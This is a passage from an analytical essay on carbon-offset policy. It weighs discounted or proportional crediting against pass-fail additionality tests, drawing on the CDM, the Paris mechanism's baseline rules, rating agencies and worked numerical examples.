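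In this main scenario, the proposed regime cut an average of 9,959 more tonnes per project each year than the existing one, and developers sold $485,800 less in credits per project. The reduction per million dollars spent on credits rose from 16,395 to 53,290 tonnes. These figures imply that spending halved, from about $970,000 to $486,000 per project, while the annual reduction rose from roughly 15,900 to 25,900 tonnes.

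Those reductions can't be the break-even rule's net effect on world emissions, which would be zero at best with half of the tonnes additional and half credited. Ruan and colleagues seem to subtract the extra emissions that false credits allow, but not those that genuine credits allow. Subtracting both would increase their proposal's advantage, because it issues far fewer credits.

The best crediting rate was around 0.4, somewhat below the additional share. A lower rate reduces false credits but makes some additional projects unprofitable. At 0.5, income from credits still brought almost all projects above 8%. Lowering the rate to 0.4 presumably lost few good projects, while much lower rates lost too many.

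The lower rate also helped when Ruan and colleagues assumed that some credits were false for another reason, such as an inflated baseline. Under the existing regime, the average reduction fell to zero once about 35% of credits were false in this way. With a crediting rate of 0.5, it stayed above zero until more than 50% were false.

### When testing each project does better

The existing regime performed better when the regulator was accurate and unbiased and the crediting rate was far from the true additional share. When the true share was 0.5, this meant a crediting rate below 0.2 or above 0.6. The margin for error is much narrower above the true share than below it, so a regulator who overestimates the share by a little more than 0.1 can do worse than an accurate, unbiased tester.

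The proposed regime also did worse relative to the existing one when the projects in the pool differed more from one another. Ruan and colleagues tested this by raising the standard deviation of returns without credits from 0.57, its value in the Chinese data, to 1.5. They therefore recommend starting with uniform categories that have plenty of data, such as wind and hydropower in China and South Korea.

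However, they choose these categories by how little the required return varies, whereas in the simulation the projects' own returns varied. Even if every Chinese wind farm has a required return of 8%, some may earn 6% and others 11%.

Ruan and colleagues concede that they calibrated the model on only one context, in which most projects registered before 2012. They had little choice, because voluntary registries don't publish the financial data they needed. They also have no data on projects that never applied for credits, and they assume that all developers misreport to the same extent. For new technologies with no track record, they would rely on experts to set the rate.

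The comparison's assumptions also favor the discount over the test. The regulator who applies the discount uses a rate equal to the true share, while the one who tests projects thinks that about 90% are additional when only 50% are. Ruan and colleagues do vary both assumptions, and the discount performs better in most of the combinations they try. But a real regulator would still need a way to find the true share, which these results don't provide.

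Their suggestion for finding the additional share is weak. They propose higher crediting rates where registration rates were higher, for example for solar power in Thailand and cookstoves in Bangladesh. Yet they treat the 94% acceptance rate for Chinese wind farms as a sign that the regulator was too lenient, and assume that only half of the projects were additional. Registration rates can also depend heavily on who is judging. Ruan and colleagues report that Brazilian biomass projects had a registration rate of 26% under the CDM and 90% in the voluntary market. It's hard to believe that the additional share differed nearly that much.

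### Crediting the part that needed the money

In *Partial Additionality*, the American legal scholars Newlin and Moffa (2025) propose crediting a project only for the part that its other income could not finance. This discount measures how much the project depends on credits, rather than the chance that it was additional, though the two approaches look similar. Newlin and Moffa compare a project that gets 10% of its revenue from credits with one that gets 50%, and call the second "more additional". Under a pass-fail test, both receive full credit.

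In the terms used here, their formula is

crediting rate = (*R* − *r*) / *R*

where *R* is the return that investors require and *r* is the return the project would earn without credits. (They call the result a discount rate, although it is the share that counts.) A forest planted purely for carbon has no other income, so they consider it fully additional. They say such projects actually start with a negative return, in which case the formula gives a crediting rate above 100% unless the regulator caps it.

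Their example is Nam Hinboun, a hydropower plant in central Laos that began operating in 2022 and registered under the Verified Carbon Standard. Its documents list a required return of 14.68%, which is high because lenders consider Laos risky. Electricity sales alone would return 9.92%. That gap was enough for the plant to pass the additionality test and claim credits for all 44,615 tonnes of CO2 it avoided a year. Under the formula, the crediting rate is (14.68 − 9.92) / 14.68, or 32.4%, so the plant would get 14,455 credits a year.

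Newlin and Moffa argue that the current rule harms other projects as well as the atmosphere. A dam that already earns two thirds of its required return from electricity can sell its credits at a price that a tree-planting project can't match, because the tree-planting project has only credits to sell. Cheap credits from energy projects may push down prices across the market and drive out the projects that depend most on selling credits.

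They suggest that the UN body that supervises the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism could adopt the formula. The governments in that agreement required projects to demonstrate additionality without describing degrees of it, but they also asked the body to develop methods. It could recommend the formula for new projects and those moving from the CDM, and the governments could then approve it.

### Whether a dam can be one-third additional

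Newlin and Moffa discuss the objection that a dam is either built whole or not built at all. If the plant needed the income from all 44,615 credits, all of its reductions are additional, and a discount might stop the next such plant from going ahead. They grant that this objection has some merit but expect it to matter less often than one might think, because politics, other income and changing credit prices also affect the decision to build.

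Newlin and Moffa add that a discount should raise the price of credits by reducing their supply and making buyers trust the remaining ones more. To make up for a crediting rate of 32.4%, though, the price would have to triple. They note that credits for removing carbon from the air sell for nearly four times as much as renewable energy credits, so a tripling is conceivable, but buyers would have to value a dam's credits almost as highly as removals. They leave a full economic analysis to others.

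A better reply is that buyers who can't get credits from the cancelled dam will spend their money on another project or cut their own emissions. If so, the world loses little, but that depends on the other project being additional, which is the question the regulator couldn't answer about the dam.

Newlin and Moffa also think the formula would benefit renewable energy. As wind and solar power become cheaper, more projects will get close to the required return, and regulators may be tempted to exclude them all. The formula would let such projects keep a small number of credits.

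However, the formula measures how far a project was from being profitable, not the chance that it was additional. A plant that fell just short may have needed credits as much as one that fell far short. The crediting rate also depends on how the analyst states the returns. Subtracting a 4% yield on safe government bonds from both figures for Nam Hinboun would leave the gap unchanged but raise the rate from 32% to 45%.

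Judging by Newlin and Moffa's own numbers, the chance was probably low. They report that the plant needed $5.61 million a year and earned $4.04 million from electricity, a gap of $1.57 million. To fill that gap, the owner would have needed about $35 per credit with 44,615 credits, or $109 with only 14,455. They cite Gold Standard's minimum fair price for renewable energy credits, which is 8.10 euros before a premium. At that price, even full crediting would have filled only about a quarter of the gap. The owner finished the plant anyway, so either it expected much higher prices or it didn't need a return of 14.68%. A reviewer who credited in proportion to the chance might well allow fewer than 14,455 credits.

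The formula also relies on figures that the developer supplies. The owner of Nam Hinboun would earn about 3,000 more credits a year for each percentage point taken off the reported return from electricity. Understating the return always earns more credits under the formula, up to full credit, whereas under a pass-fail test it helps only if it turns a failure into a pass. Ruan and colleagues avoid this by giving every project in a category the same rate, but that treats a dam that needed the money the same as one that didn't.

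## The view that additionality must be tested before any discount

The basic standard in the Carbon Offset Guide, an online handbook for buyers, is that a carbon credit should leave the world at least as well off as if the buyer had cut its own emissions instead. Credits from a wind farm that its owner would have built anyway fail this standard at every crediting rate above zero, because lowering the rate reduces the error without removing it.

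People who want projects tested first can object to where the money goes even if such errors cancel out across a large pool. Suppose developers claim 1,000 tonnes, half of them additional, and credits sell for 20 euros each. At a crediting rate of 0.5, buyers pay 10,000 euros for 500 credits, and 5,000 euros of that goes to developers who would have made the same reductions anyway. A regulator who could identify the additional half would also issue 500 credits, with the same cost to buyers and the same effect on emissions, but all the money would go to projects that needed it.

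On this view, additionality is a fact about a project, even if nobody can be sure of it. Haase, Lauer and Schneider (2025) insist in *The Carbon Credit Environmental Integrity (CENVI) Model* that a reduction is either additional or not. A reviewer's one-third confidence that a dam is additional doesn't make the dam one-third additional. The natural response to low confidence is then to demand better evidence or refuse the credits.

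Refusing a good project leaves world emissions unchanged, because the reduction is lost but no buyer can use it to emit more. According to the Carbon Offset Guide, wrong approvals are therefore the only testing errors that undermine the environmental integrity of credits. Wrong refusals still harm the host country, which loses a plant, and the buyer, which must find a more expensive way to meet its target.

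### How a discount changes who takes part

Discounting without a test can drive out the projects the scheme exists to support. This selection effect is the most serious objection to it.

A hypothetical biogas plant and wind farm would each cut emissions by 1,000 tonnes a year, and credits sell for 12 euros a tonne. The biogas plant loses 10,000 euros a year without credits, while the wind farm is profitable without them. With full crediting, each project earns 12,000 euros a year from credits, and both owners build. At a crediting rate of 0.5, each would earn only 6,000 euros. That doesn't cover the biogas plant's loss, so its owner does not build. The wind farm's owner still builds, and applies for credits as long as they bring in more than the paperwork costs. The regulator then issues 500 credits a year, all for reductions that are not additional.

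Real pools contain many projects, and some additional ones can survive on half the income. Suppose developers claim 1,000 tonnes, 500 of them additional, and the crediting rate is 0.5. If every project stays, the regulator issues 500 credits against 500 tonnes of real reductions. If the discount drives out 40% of the additional tonnes, claims fall to 800 tonnes and the regulator issues 400 credits. Only 300 of the claimed tonnes are then additional, so world emissions rise by 100 tonnes.

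The regulator could restore the balance with a crediting rate of 300/800, or 0.375. This would cut developers' income again, which may drive out more of the additional projects and require an even lower rate.

Whether a discount can make credits equal additional tonnes depends on how sensitive the additional projects are to the crediting rate. In the example, cutting the rate from 1 to 0.5 drove out 40% of the additional tonnes, or 8% for each cut of 0.1. If that pattern continues, credits equal additional tonnes at a rate of about 0.31, when only 224 of the original 500 additional tonnes remain. If each cut of 0.1 drives out 10% of the original tonnes instead, no rate above zero makes the two equal. A regulator could hardly tell these two cases apart in advance.

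A uniform discount also favours developers who exaggerate. Suppose two plants are additional, and each cuts 1,000 tonnes and needs 800 credits to break even. One developer claims 1,000 tonnes and the other claims 2,000. At a crediting rate of 0.6, the honest developer gets 600 credits and drops out, while the other gets 1,200 and builds. Haase and colleagues describe a similar process in existing schemes that have no such discount. Projects with overestimated reductions receive more credits, so they are more likely to be viable, and their owners can afford to undercut everyone else.

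### Whether higher prices or varied discounts would solve this

Defenders of discounting reply that scarcer credits should sell for a higher price. But at a crediting rate of 0.5, the price would have to double to make up all the lost income.

Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues left the overall effect open, but their market model suggests that the price would not rise nearly enough to protect heavily discounted projects. In a scenario with low demand for credits, the price in 2020 was 21 euros without discounts and 27 euros with discounts that varied by project type. A project with a 50% discount would then earn 13.50 euros per tonne reduced, down from 21. With high demand, the price rose only from 36 to 38 euros, so the same project would earn 19 euros, down from 36. Prices did rise enough to maintain the total supply of credits in one case, when demand was low and discounts varied by country,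 presumably because projects in the poorest countries had no discount and gained from the higher price.

A higher price also pays non-additional projects more. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues note that a higher price could encourage expensive new technologies, but only if the regulator can identify and exclude the non-additional projects that would otherwise crowd those technologies out.

Regulators can also vary the discount by project type, setting a low one for types that depend on credit income. Some types can stay profitable even with a high one. Destroying industrial gases costs far less than the credits bring in, so a factory could lose half its credits and still make money. Many ordinary projects may also be viable with a high discount, since most wind farms in the simulation by Ruan and colleagues remained viable at a crediting rate of 0.5. So the 40% loss in the example isn't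 inevitable.

Varying the discount by project type works worst for the types whose additionality is most in doubt. If credits add only a little to a hydropower plant's income, a 50% discount makes them matter even less to the decision to build. The plants that still apply are then even less likely to be additional, which would justify a higher discount. Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues see this as an important disadvantage of discounting doubtful types.

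### How well testing has worked

The case for testing first is much weaker if the tests don't work. Some of the best evidence that they often didn't comes from Schneider, who still wanted to keep them. In *Is the CDM fulfilling its environmental and sustainable development objectives?*, Schneider (2007) examined 93 randomly chosen projects that had already passed the CDM's additionality test. For 43% of the projects said to face barriers, developers gave no evidence of the most important ones. Some developers cited currency risk, which affects almost any foreign investment, and some said their own managers couldn't run the project. For about 30% of projects, developers hid key figures in the financial analysis and gave only the result.

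Timing was another weakness. Some developers wanted credits for periods before an auditor had reviewed their project. The rules required them to show that they had seriously considered the CDM when they decided to invest, but only 36% did. The auditors were private firms competing for developers' business, and falling prices left them little time for each project. Schneider suggested that the CDM's Executive Board should choose and pay the auditors instead.

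The roughly 40% of projects whose additionality he doubted would produce only about 20% of the credits. If none of those projects were additional, a discount of about 20% would offset their credits, half the discount one would get by counting projects.

Schneider proposed stricter tests to address these failures. Developers of large power plants would have to submit a financial analysis instead of citing barriers to the project, and show that credits made a meaningful difference. If investors required a 10% return, a project would not qualify when credits raised its return only from 2% to 3%, since investors would still reject it. In some industries, a fixed benchmark, such as the performance of the best 20% of plants, would replace individual judgments. In *Assessing the additionality of CDM projects* (2009), Schneider again concluded from the 93 projects that the tests needed substantial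 improvement.

He held that discounting can't replace testing, but he also accepted that "additionality testing will never be perfect" (quoted in Francois and Hamaide), and his own findings show why.

Some evidence of additionality is harder to fake than a projected return. The Carbon Offset Guide advises buyers to ask whether the developer had signed a contract to sell the credits before starting work, because few developers who depend on credits would risk building without one. It also advises suspicion when credits make up only a small part of a project's income, such as 5% against 95% from electricity. Neither check is conclusive, but a reviewer can compare the answers with contracts and accounts.

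Passing a stricter programme's test does not guarantee that a project is additional. Landfill gas was one of the first two categories to receive ICVCM's quality label, but CarbonPlan's *The first offset credits approved by a major integrity program* contends that some of the labelled landfill credits appear to be non-additional. Landfills are hard to judge because the owner of a site too small for the law to require gas capture may expect it to grow past the limit and install the equipment early. A test based only on current law would pass the project.

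Schneider's recent work doesn't rely much on developers' financial tests either. Haase and colleagues estimate what share of credits in each category is additional, mainly from whether projects of that type usually pay for themselves and whether the law requires them. They leave out differences in how strictly programmes test a project's finances and barriers, because the results are too subjective to compare. In one example, 20% of wind credits come from additional projects and 80% represent real reductions, so only 16% meet both conditions. Haase and colleagues use such figures to assign risk grades, and anything below 33% gets the worst grade. Someone who favours proportional crediting might instead use 16% as the crediting rate.

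### Where the rating agencies stop discounting

Companies that buy credits voluntarily can apply their own discounts by using more than one credit for each tonne they claim to offset. Several firms sell these companies ratings of individual projects for this purpose. Two of the rating firms say that a discount can't make up for non-additionality, though both earn money when buyers consult ratings before choosing credits.

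Sylvera calls a lack of additionality "a non-starter", however accurately the project measures its emissions. It accepts discounts for other faults, such as when a forest project needed the money but overstated how much deforestation would have happened without it, or when a timber company slightly overstated how fast its trees grew. It also accepts them for the risk that stored carbon will escape later.

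Sylvera's treatment of cookstoves is less consistent. Nobody can accurately measure what an efficient stove saves without a monitor on it, so the company suggests that buyers base the discount on Sylvera's additionality score. That score covers both the risk of over-crediting and the chance that the project was not additional, so a buyer who follows the advice is partly discounting for non-additionality.

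BeZero Carbon, another agency, ties the discount to a project's overall letter grade. Cross (2023), in *How to make credible claims using the BeZero Carbon Rating*, advises buyers to use 1.05 credits per tonne for projects rated AAA, 1.43 for BBB and 10 for C. These figures amount to discounts of about 5%, 30% and 90%.

The high discounts for the lowest-rated credits are hard to reconcile with BeZero's own position. BeZero Carbon concedes in *What are the key debates on BeZero’s risk-adjusted approach* that discounting can't overcome the risk that a project is non-additional, and that it becomes less appropriate further down the scale. It adds that 97% of the projects it had rated BB or lower had notable or significant additionality risk. A company that used ten C-rated credits for each tonne, believing this was very cautious, might therefore still offset nothing. BeZero suggests that buyers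 exclude projects below a grade they choose according to their own tolerance for risk.

In January 2025, a third agency, Calyx Global, published a comparison of the three firms' approaches that gives over-crediting as an example of what discounts can correct. Calyx Global (2026) scores non-additionality and over-crediting separately, so a high risk of either can produce a low overall rating. It says at least one competitor groups additionality with some elements of over-crediting, such as the risk of an inflated baseline. Separate scores seem clearly better for anyone who wants to discount only for over-crediting.

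The agencies' letter grades don't match either. Carbon Market Watch (2023), a campaign group, found that a "B" was above average at Calyx but below average at Sylvera and BeZero. A buyer who applies a discount based on one agency's scale to another agency's grade could discount far too much or too little.

The agencies' refusal to discount for non-additionality makes more sense for their customers than for a regulator with a large pool of projects. If a company buys all its credits from one wind farm and the wind farm is non-additional, none of those credits are additional. However, Cross recommends spreading purchases across countries, sectors and methods, which gives a large buyer some of the regulator's advantage.

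### Testing first and discounting what passes

Most people who favour testing accept a discount for the errors that remain. A 2013 Stockholm Environment Institute paper, co-authored by Schneider, also put testing before discounting, with the goal of a net cut in world emissions. Credits would first have to come from projects whose additionality was relatively certain. Discounts or shorter crediting periods would then leave some of the real reductions uncredited. Ruan and colleagues also combine a test with a discount, but their test only checks that the project belongs to an approved category.

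The selection effect gives a further reason to test first. If a test of the earlier pool of 1,000 tonnes, half of them additional, rejects 80% of the non-additional tonnes and wrongly rejects 20% of the additional ones, 400 additional and 100 non-additional tonnes remain. As before, each tenth taken off the crediting rate drives out 8% of the additional tonnes that passed.

| Rule | Additional tonnes that go ahead | Credits issued | Change in world emissions |
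|---|---|---|---|
| Credit every claim in full | 500 | 1,000 | +500 |
| Test, with full credit for projects that pass | 400 | 500 | +100 |
| No test, crediting rate of 0.31 | 224 | 224 | 0 |
| Test, then a crediting rate of 0.76 | 325 | 325 | 0 |

The last two rules have the same effect on world emissions, but testing first allows about 45% more of the real reductions to go ahead. Developers who needed the money also keep about three quarters of their credits instead of less than a third. Testing alone still over-credits by 100 tonnes and rejects a fifth of the good projects.

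These advantages depend on a test that can tell the two kinds of project apart. If it rejected half of each, the remaining pool would be smaller but no better, and the discount would have to be as high as without the test.

The combined design also does not account for effects outside the project. According to *General Equilibrium Effects of Carbon Offsets* (2026), the usual tests measure only a project's direct reductions and miss its effects on markets and prices. Even if a wind farm needed credits, its new supply may make electricity cheaper. If customers then use more electricity, coal and gas plants will cut back by less than one unit for each unit the wind farm supplies, and a regulator who assumed one-for-one replacement will have overestimated the reduction. A regulator could include this effect in the discount, but a project's additionality test does not measure its size.

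The hardest problem is finding out how many non-additional projects passed the test. Suppose the regulator believes the test rejects 80% of the non-additional tonnes, but it rejects only half. Then 250 non-additional tonnes pass instead of 100. At a crediting rate of 0.76, the regulator issues about 440 credits against roughly 325 tonnes of real reductions, and world emissions rise by about 115 tonnes. The regulator would see more projects passing than expected, but that could equally mean that more additional projects had applied. Checking the files again wouldn't settle it, because the projects that wrongly passed had paperwork that looked right.

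## The charge that discount figures are arbitrary

A regulator who can't count the non-additional projects that passed a test still has to set a discount, and critics often call the figure arbitrary. They may mean that nobody derived it from anything, that it comes from a formula with guessed inputs, or that negotiators chose it because enough of them would accept it. The Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, the UN's successor to the CDM, is a useful first example because its rules combine a statistical formula with two round numbers.

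### How the Paris mechanism lowers its baselines

*Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, a standard from the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC), took effect on 16 May 2025. It allows three kinds of baseline: the emissions of the best available technology, a benchmark based on the cleanest comparable plants, or the actual or historical emissions that the project replaces.

A project with a historical baseline faces a cut from the start. The developer calculates two lowered baselines and must use the lower one:

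- the historical figure reduced to the bottom of its 95% uncertainty range
- the historical figure minus 10% of the reduction that the project expects to make.

After the first calendar year, the cut must grow each year by at least 1% of the first year's baseline emissions. The other two kinds of baseline start with no cut and then fall by at least the same 1% a year. The Supervisory Body, which runs the mechanism, can exempt them, for example if the cut would leave a project with no reductions to credit.

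The factory from the opening example emitted 4,000 tonnes a year before it installed cleaner equipment and 3,000 tonnes afterwards. Suppose its historical figure is accurate to within 2%. The bottom of the range is then 3,920 tonnes. Subtracting 10% of the expected reduction gives 3,900 tonnes, which is lower, so that is the first year's baseline. It then falls by 40 tonnes a year. (A separate check against business-as-usual emissions could lower it further.)

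| Year | Baseline (tonnes) | Credits | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,900 | 900 | 10% |
| 2 | 3,860 | 860 | 14% |
| 3 | 3,820 | 820 | 18% |
| 4 | 3,780 | 780 | 22% |
| 5 | 3,740 | 740 | 26% |

Over five years the factory gets 4,100 credits for 5,000 tonnes, an overall discount of 18%.

The UN's own announcement of the rule, which Scoop carried as *Key Rules Agreed For Credible Climate Project Crediting Under UN Carbon Market* (2025), describes it differently, giving the example of baselines "10% below business-as-usual emissions". For the factory, that would mean a baseline of 3,600 tonnes and only 600 credits in the first year, a 40% discount. The formula in the standard instead takes off 10% of the reduction, a cut one quarter as large. In an earlier draft of UNFCCC's *Setting the baseline in mechanism methodologies*, the expert panel had already noted that the existing rules didn't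 specify what to compare the adjusted baseline with.

The annual 1% is a share of the baseline, not of the reduction, so its effect varies widely between projects. In the fifth year, a project that cut emissions from 4,000 to 400 tonnes would face a discount of about 6%. One that cut them from 4,000 to 3,600 would face a discount of 50%, and by the tenth year it would earn nothing. Small reductions may deserve a larger discount because they are easier to confuse with ordinary changes in output, but readers would be unlikely to guess from "1% a year" that the discounts differ this much.

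### Ambition, caution and the missing justification

The UN standard says these cuts should encourage ambition by keeping baselines below business as usual and tightening them over time. The UN announcement adds that they help avoid over-crediting. Manila Bulletin's *Justification sought on UN body's emissions baseline adjustment* (2025) quotes Martin Hession, who chaired the Supervisory Body, as saying that lower crediting levels also leave more of the benefit with host countries.

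Ambition and uncertainty each warrant a separate cut, but the first-year rule makes only one, based on whichever baseline is lower. If the factory's historical figure were accurate only to within 5%, its baseline would be 3,800 tonnes and its discount 20%, all of it due to uncertainty, with no cut for ambition. Covering both would require a discount of 28% (1 − 0.8 × 0.9).

Ten days before the standard took effect, Carbon Market Watch (2025) told the Supervisory Body that the draft gave no rationale for the 1% and that the figure looked too low. It asked for a clear justification and for the expert panel to consider a larger annual cut. It argued that if a sector will be 95% decarbonised by 2040, there will be little left to credit by then, and a baseline falling by 1% a year could still be far too generous. It didn't challenge the 10%. The words "justification sought" in the Manila Bulletin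 headline that July referred to this request.

Hession answered that the 1% is something "which we think is aligning with the Paris ambition". But at 40 tonnes a year, the factory's baseline would take almost a century to reach zero. Carbon Market Watch pointed to an alternative from the consultancy Perspectives, in which the baseline falls in a straight line to zero by the host country's net-zero date. If the factory started in 2026 in a country with a 2060 target, its baseline would fall by about 118 tonnes a year. It would get 529 credits in the fifth year instead of 740, and if crediting lasted that long, it would earn its last credits in 2034 instead of 2048.

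The 1% is a minimum. UNFCCC lists considerations that could justify a larger cut for some projects, such as a national plan for the sector, or a landfill flaring its gas instead of using it as fuel. These help decide which projects should lose more than the minimum, but they don't explain why the minimum is 1% and not 2%.

So the complaint that nobody derived the figure seems fair for the 1%, and probably for the 10% as well. Neither has changed so far. In July 2026, UNFCCC published a draft revision that would extend the standard to programmes that group many small projects together, but it keeps both figures. Other programmes also use the standard as a reference. Global Carbon Council's *GCC 2.0 Draft Standard for setting baselines below Business As Usual BAU* (2026) cites it as one of the documents its rules build on, so an unexplained figure could end up in markets the UN doesn't run.

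### Formulas that depend on a guess

Some programmes derive their discounts by calculation. Gold Standard's *Downward Adjustment Factor (DAF) Determination* sets a separate factor for each host country, linked to its long-term climate targets, with default values for 2026 to 2030. Anyone can follow the calculation behind a country's factor. But the calculation doesn't explain the target itself, which is a political promise, and governments can choose weak targets.

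The UN's uncertainty range, which covers assumptions as well as measurements, has a similar problem, because the UNFCCC allows developers to use expert judgment. One expert might think the factory's emissions without the project would have stayed within 5% of the historical figure, in which case the formula gives 800 credits. Another might think the owner could have replaced the old burners soon anyway, and set the bottom of the range 20% below the historical figure, which gives 200 credits. At 25%, there would be none. The formula and the meter readings are the same each time, so the number of credits depends almost entirely on what the expert believes about the owner's plans.

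A disputed input doesn't always change the discount much. The country formula from Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues weights emissions and income per person equally because it treats both principles as equally important. Someone could reasonably prefer other weights, but for the group that includes China and Brazil, the discount is 32% with equal weights, 29% on emissions alone and 34% on income alone. A reviewer can test any formula by changing the disputed input and seeing how much the discount changes. The guesswork is a minor flaw if the discount moves from 32% to 29%, but if a project can go from 800 credits to none, the result depends mostly on the guess.

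### Figures that negotiators chose

The American Clean Energy and Security Act of 2009, known as the Waxman-Markey bill, passed the US House of Representatives but never became law. It would have let companies cover some of their emissions with international credits. From 2018 they would have needed 1.25 of these credits for each tonne, a discount of 20%. An earlier draft applied the same ratio to domestic offsets, but the version that passed counted those one for one. The votes of farm-state members probably explain that change better than any evidence about the quality of American offsets.

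Even a bargained figure implies an assumption about how many credits are additional, whatever its sponsors had in mind, and people can check that assumption. A company that emitted 1,000 tonnes would have needed 1,250 international credits, which would have made up for its emissions if at least 80% of them were additional. If only 60% were, they would have represented 750 tonnes of real reductions, and world emissions would have risen by 250 tonnes. The implied 20% discount happens to match the one suggested by Schneider's 2007 review of CDM projects, so a political number isn't necessarily a bad estimate.

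Butzengeiger-Geyer and colleagues count such numbers as an advantage. In UN climate talks every country has nearly a veto, and the ministers who decide the figures that determine who pays need to see at a glance what a figure means for their country. The researchers therefore scored each possible reform of the CDM on whether negotiators could express it in a simple "symbolic number", and discounting by host country got the top mark. Their example is the Kyoto targets, which were cuts of 6% for Japan and Canada, 7% for the United States and 8% for the EU. The neat one-point steps mattered more than any detailed analysis.

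The study also gives an example of a poorly chosen figure. When governments defined the small projects that could use simplified CDM rules, they set the limit at 15 for all three categories, although the limits measured different things. Renewable energy projects could have up to 15 megawatts of capacity, while efficiency projects could save up to 15 gigawatt-hours a year. A 15-megawatt wind farm running at a quarter of its capacity generates about 33 gigawatt-hours a year, so the limit was more than twice as generous to wind as to efficiency. The resulting pressure eventually led governments to change the numbers.

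A bigger worry is that bargaining tends to push the discount down. Sellers want more credits and buyers want cheaper ones, so a low discount suits both. Most of the people harmed by over-crediting are not party to the sale. Some governments do negotiate on their behalf, but a bargained discount is still more likely to be too low than too high, whereas an arbitrary one could err in either direction.

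### When nobody can state a probability

A deeper objection is that no analysis could produce the right figure. *Living with uncertainty in carbon markets* (2023), a commentary from the Grantham Research Institute, a climate policy centre at the London School of Economics, distinguishes risk from uncertainty. A gambler with a loaded die faces a risk, because enough rolls will reveal the odds. A forest project involves uncertainty, because it happens only once and nobody sees what the forest would have looked like without it. According to the commentary, the chance of success for many credits "simply cannot be measured".

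If that is right, a crediting rate of 0.6 is no better founded than one of 0.5, because nobody knows enough to justify either. The tonne that the buyer emits is certain, however, and the commentary concludes that uncertain credits don't belong in accounts that treat every tonne as certain.

Verra, the certifier at the centre of the newspaper investigation that prompted the commentary, says it already allows for this. Its representative says in Sustainable Investor's *Do voluntary carbon markets help or hinder climate action* that "uncertainty values" are part of the claims. But a deduction for measurement error doesn't cover doubt about whether anyone would otherwise have cut down the trees.

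The Grantham Research Institute commentary offers a figure for buyers who lack good data, mainly to stimulate debate. The buyer divides the social cost of carbon (the estimated damage from emitting one more tonne) by the price of a credit. With a social cost of $50 and credits at $5, the buyer would use ten credits for each tonne, a discount of 90%. This has some appeal as a penalty because the buyer pays for the full damage, but it makes little sense as a measure of quality. If the price halved, the buyer would need twenty credits per tonne, though nothing about the projects had changed.

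The objection is also weaker than it seems, because a reviewer without a probability may still have a range. Suppose they can say only that between 20% and 70% of the tonnes claimed by a type of project are additional. Full credit could then be too high by 80 percentage points, and no credit could be too low by 70, but a crediting rate of 45% can't be wrong by more than 25 points either way. If crediting too much is three times as harmful as crediting too little, the rate with the smallest worst-case harm is 32.5%. The excess can then be at most 12.5 points, which counts triple as 37.5, and the shortfall can be at most 37.5.

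The range is itself a judgment, and the calculation ignores the projects that a discount would deter. But the calculation lets a reviewer defend partial credit without claiming to know the odds.

### Paying for projects without claiming to offset

The commentary's solution is to restrict what buyers may do with uncertain credits. A company could still pay to protect a forest and say so, but it couldn't subtract the credits from its emissions or call itself carbon neutral. People usually call this a contribution claim. The Science Based Targets initiative, which sets standards for corporate climate targets, already had a similar rule when the Grantham Research Institute published its commentary. Companies could use credits for avoided emissions, such as those from preventing deforestation, only in addition to cuts in their own operations and supply chains. The Paris mechanism also labels credits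 for this use "mitigation contribution units", and Manila Bulletin reports that companies are not meant to offset emissions with them.

Suppose a company could replace flights that emit 100 tonnes with video calls. If it flies anyway and buys 100 credits as offsets, emissions rise by 50 tonnes if half of the credits are additional and by 100 if none are. If it gives up the flights and buys the same credits as a contribution, emissions fall by 50 tonnes if half are additional and stay the same if none are. Buying credits as a contribution can't raise emissions, however few of them are additional. The main attraction of this approach is that people don't have to agree on a crediting rate to reach that conclusion.

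The weakness is that companies may not pay. The commentary itself says that firms buy credits, "short of altruism", to replace something more costly, and a contribution claim takes away much of that motive. Suppose a company would buy 1,000 credits as offsets but only 200 as a contribution, and 60% of them are additional. What happens next depends on whether the company would have cut its own emissions if it couldn't offset them:

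| What the company would do if it couldn't offset | Change in emissions with 1,000 offset credits | Change in emissions with 200 contribution credits |
|---|---|---|
| Cut its own emissions by 1,000 tonnes | +400 | −120 |
| Emit the 1,000 tonnes anyway | −600 | −120 |

Contribution claims are clearly better for the first company and worse for the second. To tell the two apart, we have to work out what the company would have done otherwise, so contribution claims, which were supposed to avoid the counterfactual, still require one about the buyer.

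The commentary takes the first possibility seriously and compares offsetting to household plastic recycling schemes, which followed lobbying by polluting firms and reduced pressure for tougher regulation. Contribution claims could have a similar effect if a well-advertised donation to a forest distracted from the company's own emissions.

### What defenders of discounts can reply

Defenders of discounts point out that pass-fail tests rest on conventions too. A UNFCCC baseline drawn from the cleanest comparable plants can use at most the best 20%, and methodology writers may choose 10% or 5% instead. In the draft that Carbon Market Watch reviewed, such benchmarks would also be used to test additionality.

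Suppose there are ten cement plants of equal size. The cleanest emits 0.60 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of cement and the next emits 0.64, so the benchmark is 0.62 if it is the average of the best 20% and 0.60 if it is the average of the best 10%. A new plant that emits 0.61 and makes a million tonnes of cement a year would earn 10,000 credits a year under the 20% benchmark and none under the 10% one.

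This doesn't justify the UN's 1%, but it does mean that a pass-fail test would be arbitrary too. Plants just below an arbitrary pass mark would lose all their credits and the others would be unaffected, whereas an arbitrary discount takes a small share of every plant's credits. If the UN raised its opening cut from 10% to 12% of the reduction, the factory would lose 20 of its 900 credits in the first year.

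Another reply is that refusing to discount amounts to a discount of zero. Even if nobody can show that the discount should be 40% and not 20%, that's a poor reason to count every tonne in full, because zero is further from the evidence than either figure. This is a good argument against developers who want full credit until someone proves the exact error, but it doesn't work against the Grantham Research Institute, which would stop counting uncertain credits as offsets at all.

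Finally, people can contest a published figure. Carbon Market Watch could work out that 1% a year was too slow because the draft stated the number, and the CDM's limits for small projects changed after people saw how lopsided they were. A verdict of "additional" gives critics much less to dispute. Publication doesn't guarantee a better figure, as the unchanged 2026 draft shows.

None of this answers the complaint that the 1% was not derived from anything, and the fact that bargaining tends to produce low discounts remains a good reason for suspicion. The charge that the inputs are guesswork seems the least damaging of the three, because it is mainly an objection to stating the discount too precisely. A regulator can address it by publishing a range and showing how much the discount depends on each guess.

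The UN could make its discount figures easier to check by stating how much of each discount is for caution and how much is for ambition. At the moment, a regulator who hears that the discount is too small for one purpose can reply that it also serves the other. In the factory's fifth year, the discount is 26%. If the rules assigned 10 percentage points to caution and 16 to ambition, critics could compare the 10 with measured over-crediting and the 16 with the host country's net-zero date.

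## What measured over-crediting says about the right discount

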